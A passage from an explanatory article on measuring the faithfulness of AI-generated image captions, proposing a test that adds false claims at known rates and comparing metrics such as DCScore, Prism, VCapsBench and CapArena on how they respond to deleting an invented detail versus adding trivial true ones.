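Even with all these controls, captions that make better training data are not necessarily more faithful. A model that learns from a million captions can probably tolerate scattered mistakes, because other captions contradict them, and it might gain more from extra detail than it loses from extra errors. But it can learn errors that recur. Gao and colleagues warn that mistakes in generated captions can spread to the models that train on them. Most benchmark questions in these experiments are about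 things that are in the image or video, so the scores would not readily show that a model had learned to describe bystanders who aren't there.

Developers could run a simple, direct test of whether gains in pretraining reflect more faithful captions. They could add false claims to a set of captions at known rates, train a model on each version, and measure how quickly scores fall as the rate rises. If one false claim in ten did not lower the scores, a gain in pretraining would not be evidence of faithfulness.

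### Which measures isolate faithfulness

Two edits to caption B of the shop front show what affects each measure. The first deletes the invented man, which makes the caption more faithful. The second keeps him and adds six true but trivial details, such as the colour of the mortar. A measure of faithfulness should change after the first edit but not the second. The table ranks the measures from best to worst on this test, and its figures assume perfect checking.

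| Evidence | Man deleted | Six trivial truths added |
|---|---|---|
| False claims and missing facts, counted separately | False claims fall from 2 to 1 | No change |
| Wrong and missing answers, counted separately (VCapsBench) | Improves only if a question concerns people | Little or no change |
| Share of claims that are true | Rises from 0.78 to 0.88 | Rises from 0.78 to 0.87 |
| Precision and recall in one score (DCScore) | Rises from 82 to 88 | Rises from 82 to 90 |
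| Share of right answers (Prism) | Improves only if a question concerns people | Little or no change |
| Preference between whole captions (CapArena) | Improves if the judge notices | Depends on the judge's taste |
| Models trained on the captions | Probably too small to detect | Unknown, but adds text to learn from |
| The captioner's own question answering | No effect | No effect |

DCScore rewards the padding slightly more than the correction. Its gains are still informative when caption length stays about the same, as it roughly does for RubiCap and BalCapRL, but they are much less informative for CapRL.

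VCapsBench and Prism respond in the same way to these two edits but differ on a third. If caption B omitted the number of loaves instead of giving the wrong number, VCapsBench would count one fewer wrong answer. Prism's score would stay the same, because Prism counts a declined answer as wrong. Prism is therefore better at measuring how much a caption conveys than how far a reader can trust it.

The order of Prism and CapArena is debatable. CapArena's judge is given the image and could catch the invented man, which Prism's questions would usually miss. But the judge's verdict also covers detail, style and length, and readers can't tell from the published score which of these decided the comparison.
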